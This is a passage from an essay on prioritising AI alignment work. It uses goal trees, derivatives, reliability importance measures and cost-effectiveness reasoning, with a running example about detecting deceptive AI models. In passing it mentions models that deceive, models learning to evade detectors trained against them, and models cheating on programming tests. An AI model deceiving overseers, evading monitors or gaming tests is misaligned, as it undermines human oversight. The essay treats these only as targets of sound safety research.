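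If we combine the two examples, a deceptive model is stopped if at least one detection method flags it and the managers act. Cross-questioning is critical when the managers would act (probability 0.1) and the internal method has missed the model (probability 0.4), so its weight is 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. The chain rule gives the same answer, since the link from cross-questioning to detection has a weight of 0.4 and the link above it has a weight of 0.1. The managers are critical whenever at least one method flags the model, which has probability 0.64, so their weight is sixteen times that of cross-questioning.

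Rausand points out that a component's importance on this measure doesn't depend on its own reliability, so the researcher can weigh the link above her detector without knowing how good the detector is. But she has to know how likely the managers are to act. This is inconvenient because people who build detectors usually know much more about detectors than about managers.

If she can't estimate any of the probabilities, she can set them all to one half, as Birnbaum also suggested, and see what the shape of the tree implies. In this example, the managers are then critical in three cases out of four and each detection method in one out of four. This is a crude starting point, but it would at least lead her to ask about the managers.

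The slides also cover several other measures of importance, including how much worse a system gets without a component and how much better it would get if the component were perfect. These are the results for the two goals:

| | AND goal: detection | AND goal: managers | OR goal: internal method | OR goal: cross-questioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present probability | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Derivative | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
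| Loss if it is missing | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.54 | 0.04 |
| Gain if it becomes perfect | 0.04 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

A part's absolute importance is the loss if it is missing, and under the AND goal the two parts tie on this measure. Under the OR goal, they tie instead on the gain from perfection, since perfecting either method would catch every deceptive model. Two people who disagree about which part is "more important" may be thinking of different rows of this table.

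Birnbaum's measure in its original form also applies only when the components are independent. Rausand says it can't be used when several components may fail from a common cause. Suppose better cross-questioning would mostly catch clumsy liars, and the internal method already catches those. The true weight of cross-questioning would then be well below 0.4 and might be close to zero.

Birnbaum assumed that a component either works or fails, but most alignment subgoals can be partly achieved. *Recent advances in system reliability optimization driven by importance measures* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) reviews later versions of his measure for components with several states or a continuous range, and their use in making systems more reliable with limited resources.

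The measure is useful even with poor data. Rausand suggests starting with rough estimates, calculating which components matter most, and then spending most of the time collecting better data on those. The researcher would probably improve her weights more by spending an afternoon asking people at AI companies what happens to flagged models than by measuring the detector for another month.

### Taut and slack constraints

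Some AND goals depend on quantities rather than probabilities, and then the weights can be even more lopsided. One of Zerner's readers connected the commenter's derivatives with John Wentworth's writing about constraints. Wentworth's *Constraints and Slackness Reasoning Exercises* gives the example of making aspirin, which takes equal amounts of salicylic acid and acetic anhydride. A chemist with one mole (a unit for counting molecules) of the acid and two moles of the anhydride can make one mole of aspirin. Another mole of acid would double the output, but another mole of anhydride would add nothing. Wentworth calls the acid constraint taut and the anhydride constraint slack, and he advises ignoring slack constraints while they remain slack.

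An AI company's safety team might be in the same position. Suppose its one investigator can investigate ten suspicious conversations a day, and its detector already finds forty a day that are worth investigating. Improving the detector so that it finds fifty wouldn't help, but adding a second investigator would double the number investigated.

Economists call the derivative in such a problem a shadow price. It is the gain in profit, or in whatever the goal is, from one more unit of a limited resource. Van Roy and Mason calculate shadow prices for a factory that makes cars and trucks. Extra capacity for assembling either vehicle has a shadow price of zero. An extra percent of capacity is worth about $92,000 for assembling engines and about $681,000 for stamping metal. A manager who wants more profit therefore shouldn't expand the car assembly line, even though the factory can't sell a car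 without assembling it.

Real constraints are seldom completely slack. As Wentworth notes, a chemical reaction may stop before it has used up either ingredient. Adding the plentiful ingredient then produces a little more aspirin, while adding the scarce one produces much more. The product a × c behaves the same way. In the example, neither derivative was zero, but one was six times the other.

It can be hard to tell which constraint is taut, because nobody publishes shadow prices for alignment research. In *Constraints and Slackness as a Worldview Generator*, Wentworth suggests working out what else would be true if a particular constraint were taut, then checking whether it is. His main example is the hypothesis that capital was much scarcer, relative to labour, in medieval and Renaissance China than in Europe. If it was, Chinese workers should have done by hand many jobs that Europeans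 did with machines, and investments should have earned high returns in China. The same pattern should appear in many industries.

The researcher can look for similar signs. If adoption is the binding constraint, she should find good published safety tests that hardly any developer runs. If detection is the binding constraint, she should find safety teams that have the authority to stop a release but no reliable evidence to act on. Looking for these signs is much easier than estimating c to two decimal places.

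Relieving one constraint may tighten another. Banks might have made capital easier to get in China, but only if people could enforce contracts and somebody had money to lend. A detector that examines a model's internal activity likewise needs both staff who can interpret its output and access to the model. If either is scarcer than the detector was, building the detector will change very little.

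In a comment on the aspirin post, a software engineer described a harder case, in which two systems pass work back and forth and each can look like the bottleneck in turn. Expanding only one of them brings no net improvement, because the limit comes from how they interact. Detection and training might behave this way if developers use each new detector to train models, and the models learn to evade it. A derivative that holds training fixed while detection improves would then be too optimistic.

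### A weight needs a range

Decision analysts, who help people choose between options when they have several aims, came to a similar view of weights. They usually score each option on each criterion, multiply each score by the criterion's weight and add up the results. Parnell and Trainor (2009), in *Using the Swing Weight Matrix to Weight Multiple Objectives*, object to setting the weights by asking people how important each criterion is, on the grounds that the question is poorly defined and importance weights have no mathematical definition.

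The answer ignores how much the options differ. *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (British Government Analysis Function, 2024) uses safety as an example. People may give safety a very high weight because it obviously matters, even though the worst and best levels on the scale are nearly the same. The high weight then exaggerates a trivial difference that is of little help in choosing an option.

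The remedy is swing weighting. People imagine every criterion at its worst level and decide which one they would most like to move to its best level. That swing gets a score of 100, and they score the other swings against it. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, a supplement to the British government's Green Book on appraising public spending, calls this the critical element of the method. But Parnell and Trainor, who taught at the American military academy at West Point, found that students said they understood swing weights and then went back to judging importance alone.

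The researcher's weights pass this test because she defined her scales first. Moving a subgoal from 0 to 100 adds 2 units to the root for A, 5 for B and 1 for C, so if the swing on B scores 100, the swing on A scores 40 and the swing on C scores 20. If she later decides that two years of her work could achieve only half as much on B as she had thought, she redraws the scale so that 100 points cover half the old distance. The whole swing is then worth about 2.5 units instead of 5, and a point is worth 0.025 instead of 0.05. If she kept the old weight, she would count her progress on B at twice its value.

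When criteria form a hierarchy, the Government Analysis Function finds the overall weight of an item at the bottom by multiplying the weights on the levels above it, just as the chain rule multiplies derivatives along a path. But a swing weight covers the whole distance from worst to best, while a derivative covers only the next small step. In the guide's example of a crisis centre that answers calls, going from 80 to 100 calls an hour adds 50 points of value, but going from 180 to 200 adds only about 10. An extra call per hour is therefore worth about five times as much near the bottom of the scale as near the top, a difference that a single weight for the whole range would not show.

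Adding up weighted scores also assumes that the trade-off between two criteria doesn't depend on the level of a third. The guide advises listening for people who won't state a preference because "it depends" on another criterion. This happens all the time with AND goals. For example, the value of a better detector depends on whether the managers will act. Swing weights therefore work well for comparing branches that contribute separately to the root, such as A, B and C, but inside an AND goal the researcher should use the product.

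### Thresholds and large steps

A derivative measures the effect of a small improvement, but sometimes an improvement has no effect until it crosses a threshold. Suppose the managers will use the detector only if it raises fewer than one false alarm in every 1,000 conversations, and it now raises one in every 100. Halving the false alarm rate, or even quartering it, would not change their decision. The derivative is therefore zero, although cutting the rate to below a tenth of its present level might be the most valuable thing anyone could do on that branch.

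One answer is to weigh the whole series of steps as a single task. The product manager's migration, rewrite and parallel fetching belong together because they save no time until all three are finished.

Uncertainty about the threshold reduces the problem. If the researcher thinks the managers are equally likely to require a false alarm rate of at most one in 200, one in 500 or one in 1,000, then reaching each of these levels adds a one-in-three chance that they will use the detector. Each step that reaches a new level now has some value by itself, though a step that stops between levels still has none. She could also ask the managers which rate they require.

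Thresholds are hardest to deal with when two necessary things are both missing. If a and c are both zero, both derivatives of a × c are zero, so both links get a weight of zero, even though raising a and c to 0.5 would stop a quarter of all deceptive models. This is a serious weakness of the method in alignment, where several necessary things may not exist yet. A researcher who always follows the largest derivative will tend to improve plans that already partly work, and will never start a plan that needs two inventions. She can correct for this by entering the pair as one large task and estimating the chance that both parts succeed.

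Derivatives are also inaccurate for large steps, even without a threshold. If a = 0.6 and c = 0.1, as before, and a big programme raises each by 0.2, the derivatives predict a gain of 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.14. The true gain is 0.8 × 0.3 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.18. The missing 0.04 is 0.2 × 0.2, the extra benefit from improving both parts together, which neither derivative includes because each holds the other part fixed.

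Under the OR goal, the estimate is too high rather than too low. According to the derivatives, raising the internal method from 0.6 to 0.8 and cross-questioning from 0.1 to 0.3 should add 0.26, but it adds only 0.22 because the two improvements catch some of the same models.

In these two examples the errors arise only because both parts change. Rausand shows that the reliability of a system with independent components is a straight-line function of any one component's reliability, so the derivative gives the exact effect of changing a single component, however large the change. That doesn't hold for taut constraints. The chemist who gets one more mole of acid makes one more mole of aspirin, but a second extra mole adds nothing because the anhydride has run out. Van Roy and Mason predict the factory's profit on the condition that the same constraints remain binding, and UNAM's *Marginal values*,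 a teaching text on the same mathematics, calls advice based on shadow prices "local" for this reason.

For a large change, the researcher can skip the derivatives and calculate the root's value twice, once with the tree's current values and once with the values expected after the work. Engineers do this too, using the best reliability a component could realistically reach rather than perfect reliability. One person's week of work will rarely change a field enough to need this calculation. It matters more for a funder planning a programme of several years or someone choosing a career.

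### Dividing the credit

Once c has risen to 0.7, the company stops 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% of its deceptive models. Suppose one team built the detector and another persuaded the managers. Without the detector, the company would stop no deceptive models, so the first team can claim the full 42%. The second team can claim the same 42% for the same reason, and the two claims add up to 84%. With five necessary teams, the claims would add up to five times the share of models actually stopped.

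Both teams have calculated correctly, but adding their contributions counts some of the benefit twice. Each contribution is the difference one team makes given that the other has done its work, so both include the benefit that the teams produced together. Under an OR goal, the sum can be too small instead. If two independent detection methods each catch 90% of deceptive models, together they catch 99%, and removing either one loses only 9 percentage points. The two contributions therefore add up to 18 points, far less than the 99% that the methods catch together.

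Marginal contributions are therefore a poor way to divide a prize or report how many disasters each charity has prevented. For example, a funder who pays each team for the full 42% pays for it twice.

Marginal effects still work for choosing the next task, because that choice doesn't require the contributions to add up. The researcher wants to know what will change if she does one thing instead of another while everyone else carries on as expected. With detection (a) at 0.6 and the managers' readiness to act (c) at 0.7, a small improvement in detection is worth slightly more than an equal improvement in readiness, whoever deserves the credit for the present 42%. A funder deciding whether to close both teams should instead calculate the effect of closing them together.

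## Counting the effort each task needs

The weights so far measure what a point of progress on each subgoal is worth, but not how long the researcher has to work for it. A point on training methods (B) is worth five times as much at the root as a point on adoption (C). But if the point on B takes ten weeks and the point on C takes two or three days, she should work on C.

### Effect per week of work

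The commenter on *Losing the root for the tree* who read the weights as derivatives added that a weight has units of something like effect per unit of work, such as an hour of one person's time. A line is therefore thicker when the work below it is easier, so its thickness already includes tractability, which is how much progress a given amount of extra work produces. Another reader remarked that this is the benefit-cost ratio economists use to compare public projects.

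The suggestion needs a correction before anyone can multiply weights along a path. Only the lowest link should convert weeks of work into progress, and the links above it should convert one kind of progress into another. Suppose the researcher instead wrote a gain per week on every link. The product would be a gain per week squared for a two-link path and a gain per week cubed for a three-link path, and neither quantity has a useful meaning. The ranking would also depend on her unit of time. Switching from 40-hour weeks to hours would divide the two-link product by 1,600 and the three-link product by 64,000, so a long path could drop from best to worst even though the work was the same.

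With her guesses for the lowest links, she can finally compare the three tasks:

| Task | Points per week | Units at the root per point | Units at the root per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Collect false answers for the detector | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.010 |
| B. Retrain a small model with a changed reward | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| C. Write code and a guide for a published safety test | 2 | 0.01 | 0.020 |

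The task under B comes last, although B has the thickest link to the root. Her guess for that task is low because each training run takes days and most changes to the reward will probably achieve nothing. The task under C comes first because someone else has already invented the test and she only has to make it easy to install.

She can check these rates against her two-year scales. At 0.1 points a week, two years on B would bring her to about 10 points out of 100. Either she expects to become much faster or she was too hopeful about the top of the scale. Redrawing the scale wouldn't change the product for B if she adjusted both links. On C, two points a week would take her to 100 within a year, so the rate will probably fall before then. Once it drops below one point a week, A becomes the better task.

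The commenter's example was the database migration in Zerner's story. If the migration became 1,000 times easier, its line would be 1,000 times thicker, but it still might not be worth doing. Suppose the 13 weeks assumed earlier consist of six for the migration, five for rewriting the services and two for the parallel fetching. The easier migration would take about 15 minutes, but the page gets no faster without the other two steps, which still take seven weeks. The saving per week of work would rise from about 5 milliseconds to about 10, compared with 1,200 for removing the libraries. AI coding tools can easily create this situation by making one step of a project take almost no time.

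The three steps also can't make the page more than 80 milliseconds faster, however easy they become. If they became 1,000 times easier, the team could finish them in about half an hour and would speed up the page more per unit of work than removing the libraries does. The team should then do them, but would have to find other work for the rest of the day.

A rate per week can also mislead if it leaves out some people's time. *List of ways in which cost-effectiveness estimates can be misleading* describes volunteers who do a lot of good on a small budget for snacks. Their results per dollar look excellent, but we shouldn't expect doubling the snack budget to double the results. The researcher's task under C needs the developer's engineers. If they spend three weeks on installation for each week of hers, the two points take four weeks, and C yields 0.005 units per week, half as much as A. How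 much of their time to count depends on what they would otherwise do. Taking them off another safety project would set back progress toward the root, while taking them off a new shopping feature would have very little effect on it.

When a task's duration is uncertain, a researcher should average the points and the weeks separately, then divide. Suppose a task adds one point and takes either one week or nine, with equal probability. The average is five weeks, so over many such tasks she would gain 0.2 points a week. If she averaged the two possible rates instead, 1 and 1/9, she would get 0.56, nearly three times as much. *Probability distributions of Cost-Effectiveness can be misleading* notes that for long shots such as policy campaigns, the average ratio of cost to effect may differ by orders of magnitude from the average cost divided by the average effect.

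### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

People in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the ways to do the most good with limited money and time, usually compare problems by their importance, tractability and neglectedness. The three terms began as an informal checklist, but they can be written as ratios:

- Importance = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
- Tractability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in work
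- Neglectedness = percentage increase in work ÷ extra week

Multiplying importance, tractability and neglectedness cancels the percentage solved and the percentage increase in work, leaving the good done per extra week. The same chain runs up the tree, with importance as the weight of the upper link and tractability times neglectedness as the weight of the lowest one.

To split her own lowest links in this way, the researcher needs to know how many people already work on each branch. Suppose 100 people work on A, 500 on B and 10 on C, each for 50 weeks a year. One more week adds 0.02% to the year's work on A, 0.004% on B and 0.2% on C.

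| | Importance (units per point) | Tractability (points per 1% more work) | Neglectedness (% more work per extra week) | Units per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Detection | 0.02 | 25 | 0.02 | 0.010 |
| B. Training methods | 0.05 | 25 | 0.004 | 0.005 |
| C. Adoption | 0.01 | 10 | 0.2 | 0.020 |

The tractability figures look high only because 100 points represent what one person might achieve rather than the whole problem. C has the lowest importance and tractability but ranks first because so few people work on it.

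The separate terms are easier to guess and to check, which is the usual answer to the objection that anyone who can fill in all three columns could have guessed the last one directly. The researcher can find out in an afternoon roughly how many people work on adoption, and she can ask experts to rate tractability, while "two points a week" is a hunch.

Some effective altruists think the movement relies far too much on neglectedness, which they see as only indirect evidence about what more work would achieve. The easiest opportunities in a crowded field have probably been taken, but if its 500 people have all tried the same approach, other approaches may still offer easy work. An empty field may have obstacles that keep people out. For example, someone who looked into helping people adapt to extreme heat could not find a single organisation to give money to. If only ten people work on adoption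 because developers turn away outside help, the researcher's two points a week are unrealistic, so she should write to a developer before she writes any code.

It is also easy to change the definition of the problem partway through the calculation. *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs*, a guide to these back-of-the-envelope calculations, warns that people sometimes use a broad version of a problem for its importance and a narrow one for its neglectedness. The researcher would do this if she used the importance of detecting dangerous models in general but counted only the two people who study her particular kind of false answer. One more week of work would then look like a 1% increase in effort instead of 0.02%, and her task would look 50 times better than it is.

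### Problems of unknown difficulty

The lowest link is hardest to estimate when nobody knows how much work a problem needs, even to within a factor of ten. In 2014 Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a simple model for such problems. He assumed that a problem yields nothing until the total work reaches some unknown threshold, and that reaching the threshold solves it completely. Someone who knows almost nothing about the threshold can treat every doubling between a lowest plausible value x and a highest plausible value y as equally likely to contain it. The chance of success by the time the total work reaches z is then:

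ln(z/x) ÷ ln(y/x)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose a reliable detector might take anything from 10 to 10,000 weeks. Each doubling of the work adds 10 percentage points to the chance of success, whether the total goes from 20 weeks to 40 or from 2,000 to 4,000. One extra week adds about 0.7 percentage points when the total is 20 weeks and about 0.07 when it is 200. Under this pattern, called logarithmic returns, neglectedness matters because an extra week adds ten times as much to the chance of success where people have done a tenth of the work.

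Failure so far is evidence that the problem is hard, but it also rules out the easy possibilities. After 100 weeks without success, the chance of success in the next week is 0.22%, up from the 0.14% estimated for that week at the start. In practice a researcher often knows more than this, and may be able to see, for example, that no solution will arrive this month.

In a later essay, Cotton-Barratt valued extra work by asking how much sooner it would bring the solution. He got k × B ÷ z, where B is the benefit of having the solution a year earlier and z is the work done so far. B corresponds to importance, 1/z to neglectedness and k to tractability, although he hadn't set out to reproduce that framework. Here k is p ÷ ln(y/z), where p is the chance of success before the work reaches y. Because of the logarithm, k depends surprisingly little on how much work people think the solution may take.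 If two people agree on p, but one thinks the solution may take up to ten times the work done so far and the other thinks it may take up to a million times, their values of k differ only by a factor of six.

Cotton-Barratt's example was nuclear fusion. He supposed that the world spends $5 billion a year on it, that success would be worth $1,000 billion a year, and that the chance of success is 50% by the time spending has grown a hundredfold. The estimated benefit per extra dollar is 0.5 × 1,000 ÷ (5 × 4.6), or about $22, where 4.6 is the natural logarithm of 100. If the same 50% chance required a ten-thousandfold increase, the benefit would still be about $11. He took the result as a reason to do a more careful calculation with better numbers.

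The formula fits fusion better than alignment, because a reactor that arrives a year late is still worth having, while an alignment method that arrives after the system it was meant for may be worthless. For alignment, the researcher therefore needs to estimate the chance that her work gets the solution finished before a deadline it would otherwise miss. If everyone else will put 1,000 weeks into the detector before the deadline and she adds 50, the chance of success rises by ln(1.05) ÷ ln(1,000), or about 0.7 percentage points. If she had treated her best guess as certain, she would have concluded that success depended on her work if the guess was 1,030 weeks, and given up if it was 2,000.

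Whole fields seem to follow a similar pattern. Cotton-Barratt pointed out that the number of approved drugs in the United States has grown roughly linearly while spending on drug research has grown exponentially. Logarithmic returns would produce this result, though it may have other causes. In the 1970s, the philosopher Nicholas Rescher had found the same pattern in counts of first-rate scientific discoveries.

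Cotton-Barratt explained roughly logarithmic returns by supposing that a field has about as many problems that take ten weeks as problems that take a hundred or a thousand, and that the harder ones aren't more valuable on average. Each tenfold increase in work then leads to about the same number of new solutions. This holds roughly even if nobody can tell the easy problems from the hard ones. In one of his simulations, people divided their work equally among 100 problems, each 5% harder than the one before. After 1,000 units of work, the return on an extra unit was about a quarter of what it had been after 200. With exactly logarithmic returns, it would have been a fifth.

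He expects the pattern to break down at the beginning and end of a field, and he excludes fields where one discovery outweighs all the others. Alignment is young and may well have such a discovery. He cites a study of young fields that found that the number of first-rate contributors grew with the square root of the total number of contributors. If progress followed the same rule, quadrupling the number of people would halve the value of adding one more, whereas under logarithmic returns it would quarter it.

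### How much tractability can vary

The EA Forum's *Tractability* entry recommends a 2022 post by Thomas Kwa, who argued that most problems people seriously consider differ in tractability by at most a factor of 100. His baseline was a problem that doubling the resources would have a 10% chance of solving. One doubling would almost certainly solve a problem ten times as tractable, and such problems are rare. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, for the same 10% chance. Kwa thought that 1,000 times the resources would give humanity a much better than 10% chance of starting a colony on Mars or settling the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open question in mathematics. So if somebody agrees that one cause is 300 times larger than another but dismisses it because it "might be 100x less tractable", they are making a very strong claim.

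The argument assumes logarithmic returns, which is sensible when people know little about a problem but not when they know more. When COVID-19 appeared, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine for it. Doubling spending from $1 million to $2 million would have achieved almost nothing, since neither sum could pay for delivering doses to billions of people, but doubling it from $100 billion to $200 billion might have helped a great deal. Another reader thought that attempts to steer human culture over the very long term could differ in tractability by a factor of a million or more. *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs* also advises caution with the rule, because an estimate can hide unwarranted optimism about how much of a problem anyone could solve.

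The most serious objection to using Kwa's rule on a tree is that the rule depends on where one problem stops and another begins. Suppose a researcher will solve alignment after 20 years of work. Today she is working both on alignment and on a small piece of it that she will finish by tomorrow. Her work has the same value per hour for both problems, but alignment is vastly more important than the small piece, so the small piece must be vastly more tractable. Kwa's rule may hold between problems of similar size, but a tree contains subgoals of every size, so the researcher shouldn't assume that "make AI safe" and "collect 300 false answers" are within a factor of 100 of each other in tractability.

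### Problems without an attack

Kwa allowed for problems that are far less tractable than the rest, including those that the laws of physics may make impossible to solve and those that nobody knows how to approach. He quoted Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Labs, who said that he and his colleagues never worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity, although success would have guaranteed them a Nobel Prize and as much money as they wanted. These were not important problems, he said, "because we do not have an attack."

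Hamming used "important" to mean something close to the product of all the links on the path. The upper links from teleportation would be very thick, but if nothing anyone can do today would bring it closer, the lowest link is zero and so is the product. His criterion is useful for testing a project that a researcher defends by describing how wonderful success would be. She should also be able to say what she would try first and why it might work.

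Applied strictly, though, the criterion would remove some of the most valuable branches from an alignment tree, including the empty boxes where nobody has thought of a task yet. Looking for an approach is itself a task, and it may take little effort. If the researcher thinks a month of reading has a 2% chance of turning up a workable approach to restraining AI development, she can multiply that chance by what the approach would add and compare the result with what a month on C would add. A search for a way to teleport would compare badly, because a physicist would have to study some neighbouring subject and hope it led to a new theory. Searching is more promising where people have only recently begun to look.

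### Personal fit

Two people can agree on every upper link and still have good reasons to choose different tasks, because they would make different amounts of progress in a week on the same task. Career advisers in effective altruism call this personal fit, and in the tree it is a difference in the lowest link. Someone who has spent years training models might gain 0.6 points a week on B, where the researcher gains 0.1. His product there would be 0.030 units, more than she can achieve on any task.

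When people divide work, a task should sometimes go to someone who isn't the best at it. Suppose a colleague gains 1 point a week on A and 2.5 on C, which makes him better than the researcher at both, and C has room for only one person. If he takes C and she takes A, they add 0.025 + 0.010 = 0.035 units a week. If they swap, they add 0.020 + 0.020 = 0.040. She should take C because she adds only 0.005 units a week less than he would there, compared with 0.010 less on A.

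A problem needs people with different skills, so the value of adding another person depends on which skills are missing. Formulas designed for donors tend to leave this out because dollars are interchangeable. A team of ten theorists may gain little from an eleventh but a great deal from someone who can keep its computers running. The researcher should also expect her own rate of progress to change as she learns, so a slow first month on an unfamiliar task is weak evidence of poor fit.

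### What one more researcher achieves

A few people have tried to estimate the whole path at once, from a career in AI safety to the root. A simple model on the Effective Altruism Forum measures the result in "microdooms", each a one-in-a-million chance of an existential catastrophe, which would kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. The model assumes that the field has 350 people, that a field of the ideal size, 100,000, would cut the risk by 20 percentage points compared with no field at all, and that returns are logarithmic. Under these assumptions, one more career averts 49 microdooms, or about one chance in 20,000 of a catastrophe.

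The author called the model extremely naive, and changing its assumptions one at a time shows which of them matter:

| Assumptions | Microdooms averted by one more career |
|---|---|
| Original model | 49 |
| The field already has 3,500 people | 5 |
| The ideal size is 10 million people | 35 |
| A field of the ideal size cuts the risk by 2 points instead of 20 | 5 |
| Returns are linear, and growth from 350 to 10,000 people cuts the risk by 10 points | 10 |

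The ideal size is almost entirely a guess, but making it 100 times larger lowers the answer by less than a third, because the answer depends on the logarithm of that size. The present size of the field and the total reduction in risk change the answer in proportion. People can count the field, but the total reduction is a guess about what alignment researchers disagree about most.

Another version of the model assumes that the current 350 people have already cut the risk by 10 points and that a tenth of them account for 90% of the effect. The average career then averts 286 microdooms and the median career only 31. But 286 is an average over people already in the field, and the next person to join will probably add much less. In the logarithmic model too, the first 350 people avert an average of about 290 microdooms each, nearly six times as much as the next person. A reader of a different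 estimate caught a similar mistake, pointing out that 500 researchers surely have much more than half the chance of success that 1,000 would have.

All of these versions assume that an extra researcher does no harm, but critics have suggested that her work could give decision-makers a false sense of safety, draw talented people into making AI more capable, or publicise a dangerous idea because her career depends on publishing. Each of these is a path to the root with a negative weight, and if those paths were strong enough, one more career would add to the risk. The estimates also average over everything that safety researchers do, so they can help a researcher decide whether to enter the field, but not whether to spend next week on the detector or the safety test.

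## Factors that affect every branch

The researcher has three tasks to choose from, and she is tired. She thinks a week off would make everything she does afterwards 5% more productive. Her tree doesn't help her decide whether to take the week off, because rest would help with detection, training methods and adoption but isn't part of any of them.

Mental health, the example from the comments on Zerner's post, raises the same problem because it affects every branch, while each item in a tree has only one line going up from it. The commenter proposed adding up all the paths from such an item to the root.

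Suppose one more point of mental health directly adds 0.3 points to the happiness of Zerner's chief executive. It also improves his family life by 0.5 points and his work by 0.2. If each point of family life adds 0.4 points of happiness and each point of work adds 0.1, the total gain in happiness is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.52 points. Someone who drew only the direct line from mental health to happiness would miss more than two fifths of that gain.

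### Adding up the paths

For a factor F that affects all three of the researcher's subgoals, the sum is:

dR/dF = ∂R/∂A × dA/dF + ∂R/∂B × dB/dF + ∂R/∂C × dC/dF

Each term is the product of the weights along one path. If F also affects the root directly, that adds a fourth term.

Paths are easy to miss in a bigger drawing. *A note on the multivariable chain rule*, written for machine learning students, gives a form of the rule that avoids this. Each level of the drawing becomes a table of weights called a Jacobian matrix, with a row for each upper item and a column for each lower one. Multiplying the tables in order, which a spreadsheet can do, adds up every path from bottom to top. A link that skips a level needs a stand-in item with a weight of 1.

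The researcher has planned 40 weeks of work. At her usual productivity, it would achieve this:

| Task | Weeks planned | Points gained | Units at the root |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Collect false answers for the detector | 10 | 5 | 0.10 |
| B. Retrain a small model with a changed reward | 10 | 1 | 0.05 |
| C. Write code and a guide for a published safety test | 20 | 40 | 0.40 |
| Total | 40 | | 0.55 |

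The total is 0.55 units times her productivity, where 1 is her usual level. A week off that raises her productivity by 5% is therefore worth 0.0275 units, more than the 0.020 she gets from a week on C, her best task. If she had filed the week off under A because she was working on the detector when she got tired, she would have counted only 0.005 units and kept working.

The week off is worth less the later she takes it. With half of each task's weeks left, it would add 0.01375 units, which is less than a week on C would add. The two are equal when about 29 of the 40 weeks remain. The value of the week off also depends on the 5% lasting. If it wears off after a quarter of the planned work, the week off is worth about 0.007 units.

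Productivity multiplies the gains on A, B and C equally, so it can't change which of them is best. It matters only when she compares them with something that would change productivity.

### The time left

The time left before very capable AI arrives affects how much work everyone in the field can do. In *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time* (2022), Akash and his co-authors argued that a one-year delay gives the whole alignment community another year to solve the problem. They thought that about 80% of alignment researchers were trying to solve alignment directly, and proposed that half of the researchers work on buying time instead.

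A reader expressed the argument as a formula. The work done before very capable AI arrives is N × w × t, where N is the number of researchers, w is how much each does in a week and t is the number of weeks left. Raising any of the three by 1% raises the total by 1%. In a field of 300 equally productive researchers, one person does 1/300 of each week's work. If she spent a week delaying very capable AI instead of doing research, she would therefore do as much good if she delayed it by 1/300 of a week, or about 34 minutes.

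The researcher can make the same calculation with her own tree. Earlier she counted 100 people working on A, 500 on B and 10 on C. If they all progress at the rates she estimated for herself, an extra week of work from all of them is worth 100 × 0.010 + 500 × 0.005 + 10 × 0.020 = 3.7 units. Delaying very capable AI by about 54 minutes would therefore be worth as much as a week of her own work on C.

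Buying time for alignment research is hard in practice. Linch, commenting on Akash's post, estimated that about 30,000 people were trying to advance AI capabilities and only 300 were working on alignment. He concluded that buying time was, naively, 100 times less efficient on average than working on alignment directly. If AI progress is proportional to the number of people working on it, keeping one of the 30,000 away from work for a week delays it by 20 seconds. In that time, 300 alignment researchers together do a hundredth of one person's weekly work.

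Another reader replied that only 30 alignment researchers and 3,000 capabilities researchers might matter. The ratio is the same, but the other 270 alignment researchers would have a much smaller group to influence. A law or an agreement between companies could also slow thousands of people at once. On Linch's figures, the researcher would need to prevent about 160 person-weeks of capabilities work for every week she spent. That is plausible for someone drafting a successful regulation, but not for someone talking to people at conferences.

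Other objections concern the harm that bad attempts could do. One critic considered buying time among the best uses of his own time, but expected most people who followed the advice to make things worse. Campaigners are tempted to exaggerate, and a muddled campaign might leave AI developers thinking that current training methods have already solved alignment. Developers would also be glad to use a cheap alignment method, whereas a request to stop working goes against their interests. On the other side, coordination between companies both buys time and makes them more likely to adopt safety methods, because they are no longer racing. The formula leaves out this other path to the root.

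The formula also gives every week equal weight. A delay is probably more useful when AI systems are close to being dangerous, because researchers can study systems much like the ones they are worried about. Some work has to happen in sequence, so doubling the time can achieve more than doubling the number of people.

More recent proposals for slowing down rely on political agreements rather than on individual researchers. AI 2040, a successor to the AI 2027 forecast, describes a deal to slow development. One critic called it a wish-list and doubted that any American president could put such a deal together within three or four years. Another feared that it would concentrate political power, which he considered a worse danger than advanced AI. The first objection lowers the probability of the lowest link on the path. The second adds a path with a negative weight, because even a successful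 deal might do harm.

### Research that shortens the time

Alignment research can also reduce the time left if other people use it to build more capable AI. *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* describes the problem as a game in which players unlock technologies, each of which makes others easier to reach. The final technologies include safe and dangerous forms of superintelligent AI, and somebody will immediately start building whichever is unlocked first. Players variously want profit, knowledge, or superintelligence as soon as possible. Whether research is good or bad therefore depends on what it unlocks and who else is playing.

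The standard example of alignment research that also speeds up AI development is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to give answers that people would rate highly. Christiano and others worked on it for the sake of alignment before companies adopted it for profit. It succeeded in its aim of getting complicated human preferences into a model, but it also made language models much more useful, which probably sped up AI development. Almost any alignment method with direct applications will help somebody sell a product, because an AI system that ignores its users' wishes has little commercial value.

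The researcher's task under B has this problem, because if a changed reward makes a model cheat less on programming tests, companies will want it for their programming assistants. A week on B gains 0.005 units through safer training, while bringing very capable AI forward by a week loses 3.7 units. The task therefore does more harm than good if each week she spends on it brings very capable AI forward by more than about 14 minutes.

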